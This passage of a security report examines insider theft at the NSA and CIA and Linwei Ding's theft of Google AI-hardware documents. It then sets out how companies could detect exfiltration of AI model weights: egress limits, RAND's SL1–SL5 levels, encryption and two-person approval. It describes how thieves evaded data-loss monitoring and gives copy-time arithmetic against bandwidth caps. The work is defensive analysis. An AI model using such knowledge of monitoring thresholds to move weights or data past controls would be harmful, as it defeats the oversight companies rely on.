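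The NSA's records listed at least four of the seven initiatives as complete, including the two reductions that never happened. Officials also told the auditors that they wrote some internal reports on an initiative only after declaring it finished. Congress therefore had good reason to be cautious about the figure of 34 out of 40.

### The NSA's defense of its reforms

Gregory Smithberger, the NSA's chief information officer, replied that the agency had made extensive progress in a short time and considered it a "good news story". He wrote that there were "no silver bullets" in network security and that the agency relied on several layers of defense. It also had to keep using a very complex network to produce intelligence while a government-wide move toward sharing more information was changing how that network worked.

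Much of this response was reasonable, since an agency that has just lost 1.5 million documents can't spend a year planning before it acts. The auditors accepted that the NSA had reduced some of the risk from insiders, and that nobody could eliminate it. But they criticized the agency for having no overall strategy and no way to measure whether its actions worked. The deputy chief information officer had told them that the NSA gave action priority over assessing specific risks. It did not assess the risks to its operating environment until April 2016, almost three years into the campaign. Smithberger's office asked the auditors to rewrite that passage with a phrase such as "sense of urgency", and they declined.

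His argument about layers is harder to assess because the public version of the audit doesn't describe the other 33 initiatives. Some of them may have dealt with printing or with drives that ordinary users plugged in. Still, the audit fits poorly with Bill Evanina's assurance that the post-Snowden reforms were working, though he was speaking about the whole government and the auditors had examined only part of one agency's program.

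### The same weaknesses in later reports

The NSA also has its own inspector general, whose office released its first unclassified report to Congress on July 25, 2018 (NSA Office of the Inspector General, 2018). The latest in the series, *Semiannual Report to Congress 1 October 2025 to 31 March 2026* (2026), came out on May 29, 2026.

According to The Daily Beast, the 2018 report listed a failure to scan removable media for viruses and problems with the two-person rule for data centers and equipment rooms, which the Defense Department's auditors had found only half implemented two years earlier. If drives were reaching classified computers without a required scan, the agency's control over those drives was loose in general, though a virus scan would not itself stop anyone from taking files out.

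A former NSA employee told The Daily Beast in October 2017 that most operators knew how to get anything they wanted from the classified networks onto the internet, even without USB drives. This is one anonymous person's opinion, and the person did not claim that Martin or Pho had done it, but it is a reason not to assume that controls on removable media would block every digital route.

The NSA's inspector general still listed both weaknesses more than three years later. In *NSA OIG Report Card to Congress Highlights Insider Threat Program Issues*, Burgess (2022), a former CIA officer, reviewed the inspector general's findings for April to September 2021 and noted that the NSA had not yet acted on earlier recommendations about managing removable media. The agency was supposed to begin a review by December 30, 2021.

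Congress had also ordered an audit of how well the NSA was protecting itself against insiders. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* for the same six months summarizes the result. Five years after Martin's arrest, auditors found deficiencies that increased several risks, including those related to "the introduction or removal of classified material". A separate audit of sections of the NSA's network where responsibility for monitoring was distributed led to twelve recommendations. Inspectors had also visited 57 field sites between August 2014 and December 2020 and found the same problems at site after site, including in security and information technology.

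More recent results are no better. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) says that an outside accounting firm found that the NSA's information security program did not meet the federal definition of effective, which requires a score of at least 4 out of 5. The firm tested the program between October 2024 and May 2025 and made 13 findings, some about protecting systems and detecting incidents. It attributed the findings to managers who did not consistently enforce security policies. The score covers all of information security, so it could reflect poor recovery plans as much as poor monitoring of staff.

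The 2025 report also lists older recommendations that the NSA has still not fully carried out. The oldest dates from March 2011, before Obama signed the executive order. The list gives only reference numbers, so we can't tell whether that one concerns insiders. An inspector general's job is to find faults, and an agency can have a long list of them alongside many controls that work well. But it is striking how long particular faults lasted after the NSA had agreed to fix them.

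### The CIA's Vault 7 loss

On March 7, 2017, WikiLeaks announced that it had hacking tools from the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence, a collection known as Vault 7. The center built tools for breaking into foreign computers, much as Pho's unit did at the NSA. A CIA task force investigated and reported to the agency's leaders that October. Part of its report became public as evidence in a court case, and Senator Ron Wyden then obtained a redacted excerpt from the Justice Department, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

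The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concluded that an employee had stolen at least 180 gigabytes of data in spring 2016, and perhaps as much as 34 terabytes, almost 190 times the lower figure. The report equates this range to between 11.6 million and 2.2 billion pages in Microsoft Word, or about 65,000 pages per gigabyte. Prosecutors in Martin's case had used 10,000 pages per gigabyte, which put the fifty terabytes on his devices at 500 million pages. At the CIA's rate, the total would be more than three billion.

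The range is so wide because investigators had few records to work from. The stolen tools were on a software development network called DevLAN, which had no user activity monitoring and no thorough record of what people did on its servers. The task force acknowledged making "educated assumptions" about how much was stolen and when.

Another of its conclusions fits better with the lower part of the range. Investigators believed, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the "Gold" folder, which contained the final versions of the tools, partly because the folder's size, several terabytes, made it harder to export. That size would not have been much of an obstacle to a thief who had managed to remove 34 terabytes. However, the folder was also better protected than the rest of the network, so its size may not have been the reason it wasn't taken.

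DevLAN users also shared administrators' passwords, old data stayed available indefinitely, and there were no effective controls on removable media. People on the network could access most of the sensitive tools whether or not they needed them. Even so, DevLAN met all the CIA's requirements at the time. The agency had secured its main office network early, but it let the teams that ran separate "mission systems" decide how far to police themselves. The 2012 standards had called for the ability to monitor all classified networks, but the CIA was slow to extend monitoring to these systems because of what the task force called "resource choices and cultural resistance".

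The CIA did not discover the theft until WikiLeaks announced it about a year later. The task force wrote that if the thief had given the data to a hostile state and nobody had published it, "we might still be unaware of the loss", and that the same would be true for the vast majority of data on the agency's mission systems. This is unusually strong evidence because CIA staff wrote it for internal use and had no obvious reason to make their agency look worse than it was.

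The task force also found that the CIA had failed to act in a coordinated way on warning signs about one or more people with access to its secrets. The medical, personnel, security and counterintelligence offices did not always share what they knew. The 2012 standards were meant to solve this problem by requiring such offices to send information to a central program. Such a program could have combined information like Martin's drinking, debts and conflicts at work.

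When the excerpt became public, a CIA spokesman, Tim Barrett, declined to discuss it but told reporters that the agency works to use "best-in-class technologies", according to SecurityWeek. The task force thought it would be unfair to blame the people managing the center in October 2017, because most of them had arrived after the theft.

### Whether working controls would have caught Martin or Pho

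Some of the missing controls would not have affected Martin or Pho. The two-person rule protected server rooms, and neither man is known to have needed to enter one. Monitoring of privileged users would have covered them only if they had privileged access. Martin may have had it for a time, since a former colleague remembered him setting up accounts. None of the seven initiatives in the 2016 audit dealt with paper, the form in which Martin probably removed most of the documents in his indictment.

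The CIA case is a closer match for Pho's, because he did the same kind of work as the programmers on DevLAN. If the NSA's developers also had their own network with looser rules, he could have copied tools without leaving much of a record. But the NSA has never described the system he worked on.

Even good monitoring might not have been enough. The CIA task force wrote only that monitoring and server audits "could have deterred, detected, and possibly prevented" the Vault 7 theft. Programmers routinely copy code, so an analyst reading a log of Pho's activity would have had to notice that some of the copies were not needed for his work. This would have been easier if the log showed files going to a removable drive he wasn't authorized to use.

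Even if the NSA and the other agencies had put a fully working program in place by the May 2013 deadline, they would have missed about fifteen years of Martin's removals and three of Pho's. They could still have caught either man during any later removal, and a search of his house would then have uncovered the material he had taken earlier.

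## Linwei Ding's removal of AI secrets from Google

Google was logging its employees' file transfers when Linwei Ding, one of its software engineers, began copying confidential files to a personal account on May 21, 2022, but it did not find out about those copies until about December 29, 2023. Ding, a Chinese national also known as Leon, had joined Google in May 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI supercomputers. While still employed there, he helped one Chinese startup look for investors and founded another. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of stealing trade secrets, meaning valuable business information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret.

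The files were documents about chips, machines and software, not model weights. The case is therefore evidence about whether a large AI company notices small files leaving its network, and it reveals little about whether the company would notice a transfer of terabytes.

### What the files described

The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) divides the trade secrets into seven categories. Three concern tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips that Google designs for itself. They cover the chip's internal components, the machines built around it, and the software that spreads work across many chips. Two cover the machines and software that Google built around graphics processing units (GPUs), which it buys from another company. The last two cover a custom network card that moves data quickly between computers.

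A competitor with these documents could learn a lot about how Google builds a supercomputer for training large models, but it would still have to obtain chips, build the machines and train its own model. Ding's job also gave him authorized access to confidential information about the AI models that ran on the supercomputers, but prosecutors did not accuse him of taking any model's weights.

The number of files prosecutors alleged Ding took rose from more than 500 in the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) to more than 1,000 a year later. After the trial they put the total at 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. Only 105 of the documents were at the center of the trial. When the jury convicted Ding, the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer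 Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* cited more than two thousand pages containing trade secrets, which may be the combined length of those 105 documents. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reported over 14,000 files, probably a mistake for pages.

None of these sources gives the size of the collection in bytes. At the rate prosecutors used in Martin's case, 10,000 pages per gigabyte, 14,000 pages would be 1.4 gigabytes. Ding's first series of uploads lasted until May 2, 2023, so the average would be about 4 megabytes a day, roughly the size of one phone photograph. His pace was probably uneven, since prosecutors said he uploaded roughly 50 of the trade-secret documents in 2022 and a second batch in 2023. But even if he had uploaded everything in one afternoon, he might have stayed under a limit on outgoing data, because 1.4 gigabytes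 is about the size of a film. One terabyte of model weights would be about 700 times as large.

### The monitoring Google had in place

Google's data loss prevention system, software meant to detect confidential material leaving a network, monitored and logged certain transfers. The company also logged employees' network activity, including file transfers to outside storage services. Automated tools and human analysts regularly reviewed badge records and login locations. If someone's badge opened a door in one place while their account was in use somewhere else, the security team would receive an "Impossible Location Signal". Google automatically limited network access for employees who traveled to China.

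This description comes from prosecutors, who had to prove that Google had taken reasonable measures to protect its secrets. They also said only employees whose jobs related to the subject could see the most sensitive material. Ding's lawyers disputed that. They told the jury that many of the 105 documents were open to more than 160,000 Google employees and that some had no confidentiality notice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). They also said Google had labeled a picture of a cartoon confidential.

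The jury evidently found Google's measures reasonable, but that is a legal minimum that a company can meet with weak security. Tighter permissions might not have kept Ding away from much of this material, since it was close to his own work. But they could have made him easier to catch, because an analyst has little reason to question an engineer for opening a document that 160,000 people are allowed to open.

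None of this monitoring flagged the first uploads. Ding evaded the data loss prevention system, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. A Google security manager testified that the way Ding copied the material got it past the company's internal security (Eslinger 2026, *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told*). Yet Google had traces of the transfers in its records for more than a year and a half before its investigators found them by searching Ding's network history.

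Ding also spent almost five months of the upload period in China, from October 29, 2022 to March 25, 2023, and met with investors there. Prosecutors did not say whether Google knew about the trip or whether he uploaded anything during it.

### An alert, an affidavit and a talk in Beijing

The superseding indictment gives dates for the main events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 21, 2022 | Ding begins uploading files to a personal Google Cloud account |
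| June 13, 2022 | He begins receiving emails about a job as chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Chinese startup |
| May 2, 2023 | The first series of uploads ends |
| May 30, 2023 | By this date he has founded his own startup, Zhisuan |
| November 24, 2023 | He presents Zhisuan to investors at a conference in Beijing |
| December 2, 2023 | While in China, he uploads more files to a second personal account; Google detects this within six days |
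| December 8, 2023 | He speaks to a Google investigator and signs a statement that he has deleted everything |
| December 14, 2023 | He books a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7 |
| December 26, 2023 | He resigns |
| About December 29, 2023 | Google learns of the Beijing talk, cuts off his access and discovers the earlier uploads |
| January 6, 2024 | The FBI searches his home |

Google therefore discovered the uploads 587 days, or just over 19 months, after they began. Ding had finished the first series 241 days before the discovery, so Google had no chance to interrupt it.

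Google's monitoring detected an upload by Ding in December 2023, but it is unclear why it caught that one after missing so many others. Ding may have copied the files differently, or his location may have made the security team more suspicious. Ding told the investigator that he wanted a record of his work and did not intend to leave Google. He did not mention his startups or the files he had taken earlier.

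At that point Google knew that an engineer had sent confidential files to a personal account, and it had records that would have revealed the rest. The public record doesn't show whether its investigators didn't look far enough back or looked and missed the earlier uploads. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credited the company with detecting the exfiltration, but that is true only of the December files.

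The delay gave Ding time to make another copy. According to the US Department of Justice, he downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which means after December 12 and at least four days after he signed the statement that he no longer had any such information. Until then, the files had been in an account on Google's cloud service. Once they were on his computer, he could copy them again without leaving any trace that Google could see.

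Ding also had a colleague scan his badge at his U.S. office on December 4, 6 and 8, while he was in China. Google discovered this only around December 29, when investigators watched video from the building's entrance. The location alert might have shown that Ding was in China if he had logged in from there on those days, but prosecutors did not say whether he had or whether the alert went off.

His talk at the Beijing conference five weeks earlier finally drew Google's attention to the whole theft. Nobody has said publicly who told the company about the talk. A Zhisuan document that Ding sent to colleagues that month referred to Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". An engineer who quietly passed the same files to an existing company would have had no reason to speak at a conference. Google might still have caught Ding without the talk,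 since he resigned less than three weeks after an investigator had questioned him, and a careful review of a departing employee could have turned up the old uploads. By then he already had a ticket out of the country, and the FBI searched his home the day before the flight.

### Fourteen convictions, then seven

Ding's lawyers said that he had copied personal notes to help him remember his work. "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them," his attorney Grant Fondo told the jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The Wire China reported that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the files to anybody. They relied on the timing, arguing that Ding uploaded more Google documents when potential investors wanted more technical detail. Their expert witnesses testified that the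 documents would let him skip large parts of designing an AI supercomputer.

The timing is decent evidence that Ding meant to use the files for his business, especially alongside his promises to investors that he could replicate Google's technology. It does not show that he ever used them. His lawyers compared the documents to a single piece of a complicated puzzle and said much of Google's advantage came from the billions of dollars it had spent on equipment.

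On January 29, 2026, after about three hours of deliberation, the jury found Ding guilty on all fourteen counts, one of trade-secret theft and one of economic espionage for each of the seven categories. For the espionage counts, prosecutors also had to prove that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or an entity it controlled.

Judge Vince Chhabria doubted that prosecutors had proved what Ding intended when he took the files. Ding had taken them by spring 2023, but the evidence of his plans to work with Chinese state entities came mostly from that autumn. Chhabria said at a June hearing that it was "very hard" to infer Ding's earlier intent from what he did later, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors pointed to the December download, when his plans were clearer. Chhabria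 replied that moving files he had already stolen to another device was hardly a new theft.

In late June Chhabria refused to order a new trial and left the espionage question for later, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that on August 20 he acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts and let the seven theft convictions stand. He found that the trial evidence showed a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Chhabria was deciding whether Ding had worked for China, not how good Google's security was, but if the description is fair, a rather disorganized thief avoided discovery at one of the world's largest technology companies for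 19 months.

Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss, according to *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026), published by the legal news service MLex. Miller (2026) reported for MLex that on September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus a day in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution.

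Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October 2026 the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities with ties to him, Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. The State Department decided on the sanctions and did not have to prove to a jury that any of the five had received Google's files.

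### Other insider cases and stolen weights

Google had lost confidential technical information to an insider before Ding's case. Anthony Levandowski, who later became an Uber executive, pleaded guilty to one of 33 counts of trade-secret theft from Google's self-driving car program, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison in 2020, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*.

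An FBI official called the Ding verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, but Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of those charges seven months later. The official's claim also did not cover ordinary trade-secret cases such as Levandowski's, so it is weak evidence of how often insiders take material from AI companies.

Some accusations that sound like theft of model weights concern distillation or hardware instead. The Next Web noted that the White House had accused China of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Distillation can reproduce some of a model's abilities, and it requires only a way to send the model questions. The weights never leave the company, so software that guards the weight files would not detect it. The same article mentioned an investigation of an Nvidia employee over chip smuggling and charges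 against Super Micro's co-founder over server exports, but neither is a finding that anyone copied a model.

None of these cases is a confirmed theft of a leading model's weights, but they don't rule one out. Prosecutors can charge only a theft that somebody has discovered, and a company that discovered one might keep it secret to protect its reputation or an investigation. Google's loss became public only when prosecutors unsealed the first indictment on March 6, 2024, more than two months after the company found the uploads.

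## Catching a theft of model weights by the volume of data moved

Ding's files were small enough to pass for ordinary work traffic, but the weights of a leading AI model can take up more than a thousand times as much space. Size is the main hope for detecting a theft of weights, because a company could notice that much data leaving its network even if it didn't know who was taking it or why. RAND (2024) based its study of weight security partly on the assumption that copying was easier to monitor or prevent because the largest models already took up terabytes.

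### From parameters to terabytes

Engineers also call the weights a model's parameters, and a short formula gives the size of the files:

size of the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

The weights of a model with one trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes if its developer stores each parameter as a two-byte number. Developers use number formats of different lengths, so the size depends on both the format and the parameter count. Outsiders often don't know even the parameter count. For OpenAI's GPT-4, RAND relied on an outside estimate that put the weights in the terabytes.

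The time needed to send the files is their size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. One terabyte is eight trillion bits, so a connection that carries one billion bits a second (1 Gbit/s) needs 8,000 seconds. The table assumes that the copy has the whole connection to itself:

| Speed | Most data it can carry in a day | Time for 1 terabyte | Time for 2 terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 10.8 terabytes | 2.2 hours | 4.4 hours |
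| 10 Mbit/s | 108 gigabytes | 9 days | 19 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 10.8 gigabytes | 93 days | 185 days |

Even the slowest of these connections could carry more than Martin's long-run average, which was at most 6.8 gigabytes a day.

At the top speed, a thief could finish overnight, before an analyst read the alert the next morning. At the bottom speed, copying one terabyte would take three months, which would give the company time to notice, but only if somebody was looking. Google took 587 days to discover Ding's first uploads, more than six times as long.

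### How an egress limit works

A company first has to decide where to measure. It puts the machines that hold the weights in a separate part of its network, closes most of the connections out of that area and measures how much data leaves through the rest. This takes work because engineers have to find out what data is leaving and which of those transfers they need. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), building such limits forced the company, which makes the Claude models, to understand how data was flowing out of its internal systems, and this also helped it detect and respond to other threats.

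The meter adds up the bytes going out across all connections over an hour, a day or longer. Unlike Google's data loss prevention software, it does not need to inspect what the data contains. But a stolen model and a large backup can produce the same count, so a person still has to investigate when the count jumps.

Staff next set an alarm threshold by recording normal traffic for several weeks, including the busiest days, and choosing a level somewhat above the peak. Suppose that an area usually sends out 20 gigabytes a day and never more than 30. An alarm at 40 gigabytes would seldom go off by accident, while a 2-terabyte copy made in one day would be 50 times the threshold. If the equipment also blocks traffic beyond 40 gigabytes a day, the copy would take at least 50 days, even if everyone ignored the alarm and all other traffic stopped. A lower threshold would slow the copy further, but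 it would also cause more false alarms and interrupt more work.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the output of language models, explains how a hard cap on outgoing data limits theft whatever method the attacker uses. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data center over the network, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes that way. RAND recommends building the strictest caps into hardware, such as cables that cannot carry more than a certain amount of data, so that the limit does not depend on software that an intruder might control.

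Legitimate traffic is the main difficulty. A reply of about 350 words is roughly 2 kilobytes. If a popular service sent 500 million such replies a day, it would send out a terabyte of text daily, which would equal the size of a 2-terabyte model in two days. A limit on total volume would be of little use for such a service. A research group that needs only test results and charts from its machines could accept a much lower limit.

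This may explain part of a disagreement about output limits among the experts RAND interviewed, since both sides could be right about different systems. Some called the limits an "incredibly useful" tool that would hardly affect legitimate work. Others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm that work.

Companies can ease the conflict by sending out less data. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, suggest keeping the systems that need the most data inside the protected area, combining results there, and removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes compression, which shrinks text much more than it shrinks weights. In its most restrictive design, a very capable model would only answer short questions from a weaker model, which would then write the full reply for the user.

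Detecting theft by data volume works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs people need. Thiergart and colleagues state this as an assumption and call for other controls wherever it fails. RAND warned that limits on output might stop being practical if much smaller models became dangerous enough to protect. It advised companies to leave a wide safety margin and not to base the limit on file size alone. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) and *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) test whether a company can check that a model's outputs match the expected computation.

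### RAND's five security levels

RAND's study introduced the security levels, SL1 to SL5, that people in the field now use to discuss weight security. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff members of leading AI companies. The study defines each level by the attackers that a system could probably stop, and lists measures that might achieve that level. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

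| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Suggested limit on outgoing data |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | None |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | None |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Less than 1 percent of the weights' size a year, for one type of staff access |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | About 5 percent of the weights' size a year, across all network connections |
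| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 50 gigabytes a month from an isolated network, by any route |

The SL4 limit looks looser than the SL3 limit, but it covers every network connection out of the protected area, while the SL3 limit applies only where staff run their own code on the weights. For a 2-terabyte model, 5 percent a year is 100 gigabytes, or about 274 megabytes a day, enough for roughly 137,000 replies of 2 kilobytes each. A single server might manage with this, but a data center serving millions of people could not. RAND allows the protected area to be a single server or a whole data center, and it acknowledges that choosing the right percentage would take more research.

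Some of its other figures are also hard to reconcile. As an example for SL3, RAND suggests giving each approved researcher 1 gigabyte of output a month and capping accounts at, say, fifty. Fifty researchers could together take out 600 gigabytes a year, or 30 percent of a 2-terabyte model, far above the suggested total of less than 1 percent. A company that adopted individual quotas would have to add them up to know its actual limit.

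RAND's security levels first cover insiders at SL3. RAND left them out of SL2 even though it considered them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company could therefore meet the SL2 benchmark and still have little protection against a dishonest employee.

At SL3, RAND would let no more than 20 people copy the weights and no more than 50 work with them directly on an isolated network. Nobody would have permanent access, and anyone with access would go through extensive screening every six months. Most staff would use software that lets them run or adjust a model without reading the weights themselves. The experts disagreed strongly about the numbers. Some thought a company could not secure its weights unless it cut access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable.

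RAND also recommends that companies train employees to report suspicious behavior. It cites a Defense Department study which found that in almost 40 percent of cases where an employee was convicted of exfiltration, people had noticed something concerning before the arrest. That is a good reason to make reporting easy, but the study recorded no such warning in most cases, and it could not include thieves who were never caught.

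Another SL3 measure is a decoy, such as a fake copy of the weights that no employee has a reason to open. Any access to it would set off an alert, with few false alarms. RAND noted that many experts nonetheless believe decoys don't work.

At SL4, people with direct access to the weights would go through a program modeled on the one the US military uses for staff who work with nuclear weapons. At SL5, nobody would interact with the system alone. RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

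The March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues addresses that problem. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants AI companies to be able to reach the top level by 2028 or 2029. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. It proposes keeping the most sensitive models in "weight enclaves", isolated areas inside a network that itself has no outside connections. Each enclave would stay within one building, and hardware would limit how much data could leave it.

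The draft expresses doubt that a private company can vet its employees well enough, and lists this as an open question. It also acknowledges that the cap could make it impractical to train one model across several distant data centers, because the sites have to exchange so much data.

The draft lists the security chief of OpenAI, the deputy security chief of Anthropic and a former security chief of Google DeepMind as contributors. According to the draft, contributors do not necessarily endorse it, so their names are not evidence that any of these companies has adopted its measures.

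In July 2026, RAND adapted the five levels to the know-how behind AI systems, where measuring volume is much less useful.

### A disk carried out of the building

Model weights are large enough to be conspicuous on a network, but their size does little to expose someone carrying them out of the building. Two terabytes fit on a pocket-sized external drive, which network monitoring would not detect. RAND's monthly limit at SL5 covers drives and paper as well as network traffic, but people have to enforce it for drives and paper through reviews and inspections.

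Keeping few copies is the simplest safeguard. If researchers can duplicate the weights freely, the company has to guard every machine where a copy might end up. At SL3, RAND would have the company keep the weights in a small number of centrally managed places and require several people, including a senior executive, to approve each additional full copy.

Encryption protects the weights even if a thief gets a copy out. It scrambles the files so that a stolen drive is useless without the key, a secret number that reverses the scrambling. The company therefore has to guard the key at least as carefully as the weights.

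One way to do this is to keep the key in hardware that never releases it. The chip that runs the model decrypts the weights internally and sends out only the model's answer. Even an administrator with full control of the surrounding computer would not see the key or the decrypted weights. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this approach, called confidential computing, was an important next step, but in 2024 they did not consider it ready for everyday use with AI chips. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps between commercial chips and what SL5 requires. They warned that chipmakers need years to develop such features, so AI companies have to ask for them early.

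Under two-person approval, one employee cannot open or copy the weights without a colleague's consent. This would not stop two people working together, and it is less effective if the second person reviews requests carelessly. But a thief has to find an accomplice or deceive someone, and the process creates a record of who asked for access and why.

The last safeguard is controlling removable media. RAND would disable USB ports for unapproved devices at SL3. At SL4 it would remove the ports or fill them with epoxy, and ban phones, laptops and USB drives from the area around the machines. Thiergart and colleagues would place the machines in rooms based on ICD 705, the directive that governs SCIFs, and require at least two authorized people to be present at all times.

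The draft would also require any transfer too large for an enclave's network cap to travel on encrypted physical media, so some employees would routinely carry entire models by hand. They would resemble the NSA's data transfer agents, whose number the agency could not document. An AI company that adopted this design would need an accurate list of its couriers and drives, and would have to keep the encryption keys away from the couriers.

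### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 is a level on the company's own scale, which is separate from RAND's. The security part added more than 100 controls and was meant to make Anthropic "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

Anthropic described most of these as established practice at other security-conscious organizations. It considered its egress limits more unusual and called them "preliminary". In a shorter announcement, Anthropic said its systems could block suspicious traffic when they detected unusual bandwidth use. It expected the limits to eventually be low enough to make it very difficult to exfiltrate weights before anyone noticed, which implies that they were not that low yet. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*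 cites Anthropic as using egress limits to obtain strong guarantees, but Anthropic's own description was more modest.

Anthropic did not publish the size of the weights, the traffic limit or the normal level of traffic. Without these figures, outsiders cannot calculate how long it would take to copy the weights. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, since they would help a thief plan, but the public has to trust the company about how strong the control is.

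Anthropic described two-person approval in more detail. An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get permission from a second person at the time of the request. That permission expires automatically. It also listed procedures for securely destroying storage media, along with automated alerts and monitoring of access to the weights.

The ASL-3 standard has a large gap because it excludes the employees best placed to copy the weights. It covers "basic" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people without even temporary access to systems that process the weights. It does not cover "sophisticated" insiders, a group that includes anyone who has lasting access or can request temporary access, regardless of skill.

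Anthropic made this change on May 14, 2025, the same month that it activated the protections. Before then, its policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence. The broader exclusion means that Anthropic did not claim its defenses were strong enough against the employees it covers. Its controls may still help stop a theft by one of them, since two-person approval applies to exactly these people, and Anthropic said that it would keep improving protections against more sophisticated insiders.

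Anthropic has since set further goals in a public roadmap. As of May 2026, it planned to have comprehensive central records of its critical AI development work by January 2027 and to use AI to search them for concerning behavior by insiders. It also aimed to complete most of a list of security improvements by July 2027. The public version omits some details to avoid helping attackers, but all full-time employees can read the complete roadmap.

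The roadmap also suggests that practice may remain far from the SL5 draft. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it might eventually need to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, and that egress limits were a step in that direction. A year later, after initial discussions, it doubted that such networks would be feasible within the next one to two years, though it planned to keep studying them. It expected that powerful AI might arrive in the same period.

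Anthropic holds several security certifications that required outside audits, including ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. It also reported that outside auditors had reviewed an early design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. These reviews are evidence of an organized security program, but they do not establish that Anthropic's egress limits would stop a theft, because a company can earn a general security certificate without having such limits.

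Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, includes rules for external review of the company's reports on the risks of its models. A reviewer may find weak arguments or missing evidence in such a report, but testing the controls directly would be more informative. RAND recommends two such tests at SL4: software inside the protected area that continually tries to send itself out, and a team that searches by hand for ways to remove data. Anthropic hires specialists to simulate attacks on its systems, but its 2025 report did not include their results.

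## How far the NSA cases carry over to model weights

Outsiders can see little of how well AI companies' controls work, so they have to judge the insider risk partly from thefts of other things. Four cases have enough public detail to compare:

| Case | Access | Exit route | Volume | Time to discovery | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin | Contractor with a Top Secret/SCI clearance, placed at several agencies | Paper; probably also removable media | Unknown; officials first estimated 50 terabytes of data of all kinds on his devices, then cut the figure | Close to two decades | Kaspersky researchers, according to press reports |
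| Pho | NSA employee who wrote hacking tools | Paper and digital files; method unknown | Unpublished | About five years | Possibly Israeli intelligence, according to press reports |
| Vault 7 | CIA employee; users of the network could reach most of its tools | Unknown; the network had no effective controls on removable media | 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes | About a year | WikiLeaks, which announced that it had the tools |
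| Ding | Google engineer who worked on AI supercomputer software | Uploads to a personal cloud account | About 14,000 pages, perhaps 1.4 gigabytes | 587 days | Google, after learning of his talk in Beijing |

In all four cases, the owner probably learned of the main theft from outside. Google found Ding's uploads in its own logs, but The Wire China reported that security officials looked because they had received a tip about his activities in Beijing. Google's monitoring did catch one of his later uploads within six days. There is no public evidence that monitoring caught any other removal in the table.

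The times to discovery are poor measures of how well each organization was watching, because they depend mostly on when somebody else acted. If WikiLeaks had announced Vault 7 a year later, the CIA's time to discovery would probably have been two years instead of one.

### The argument from the agencies to AI companies

The pessimistic argument about model weights has five steps:

1. The NSA and the CIA had large budgets, background checks, the criminal law and decades of experience with spies.
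2. Insiders still removed secrets from both agencies, and it took between one and twenty years for anyone to notice.
3. AI companies are younger, vet their staff less thoroughly and have fewer legal powers.
4. Model weights are no easier to watch than the files the agencies lost.
5. An AI company will therefore probably miss a theft of its weights for a long time too.

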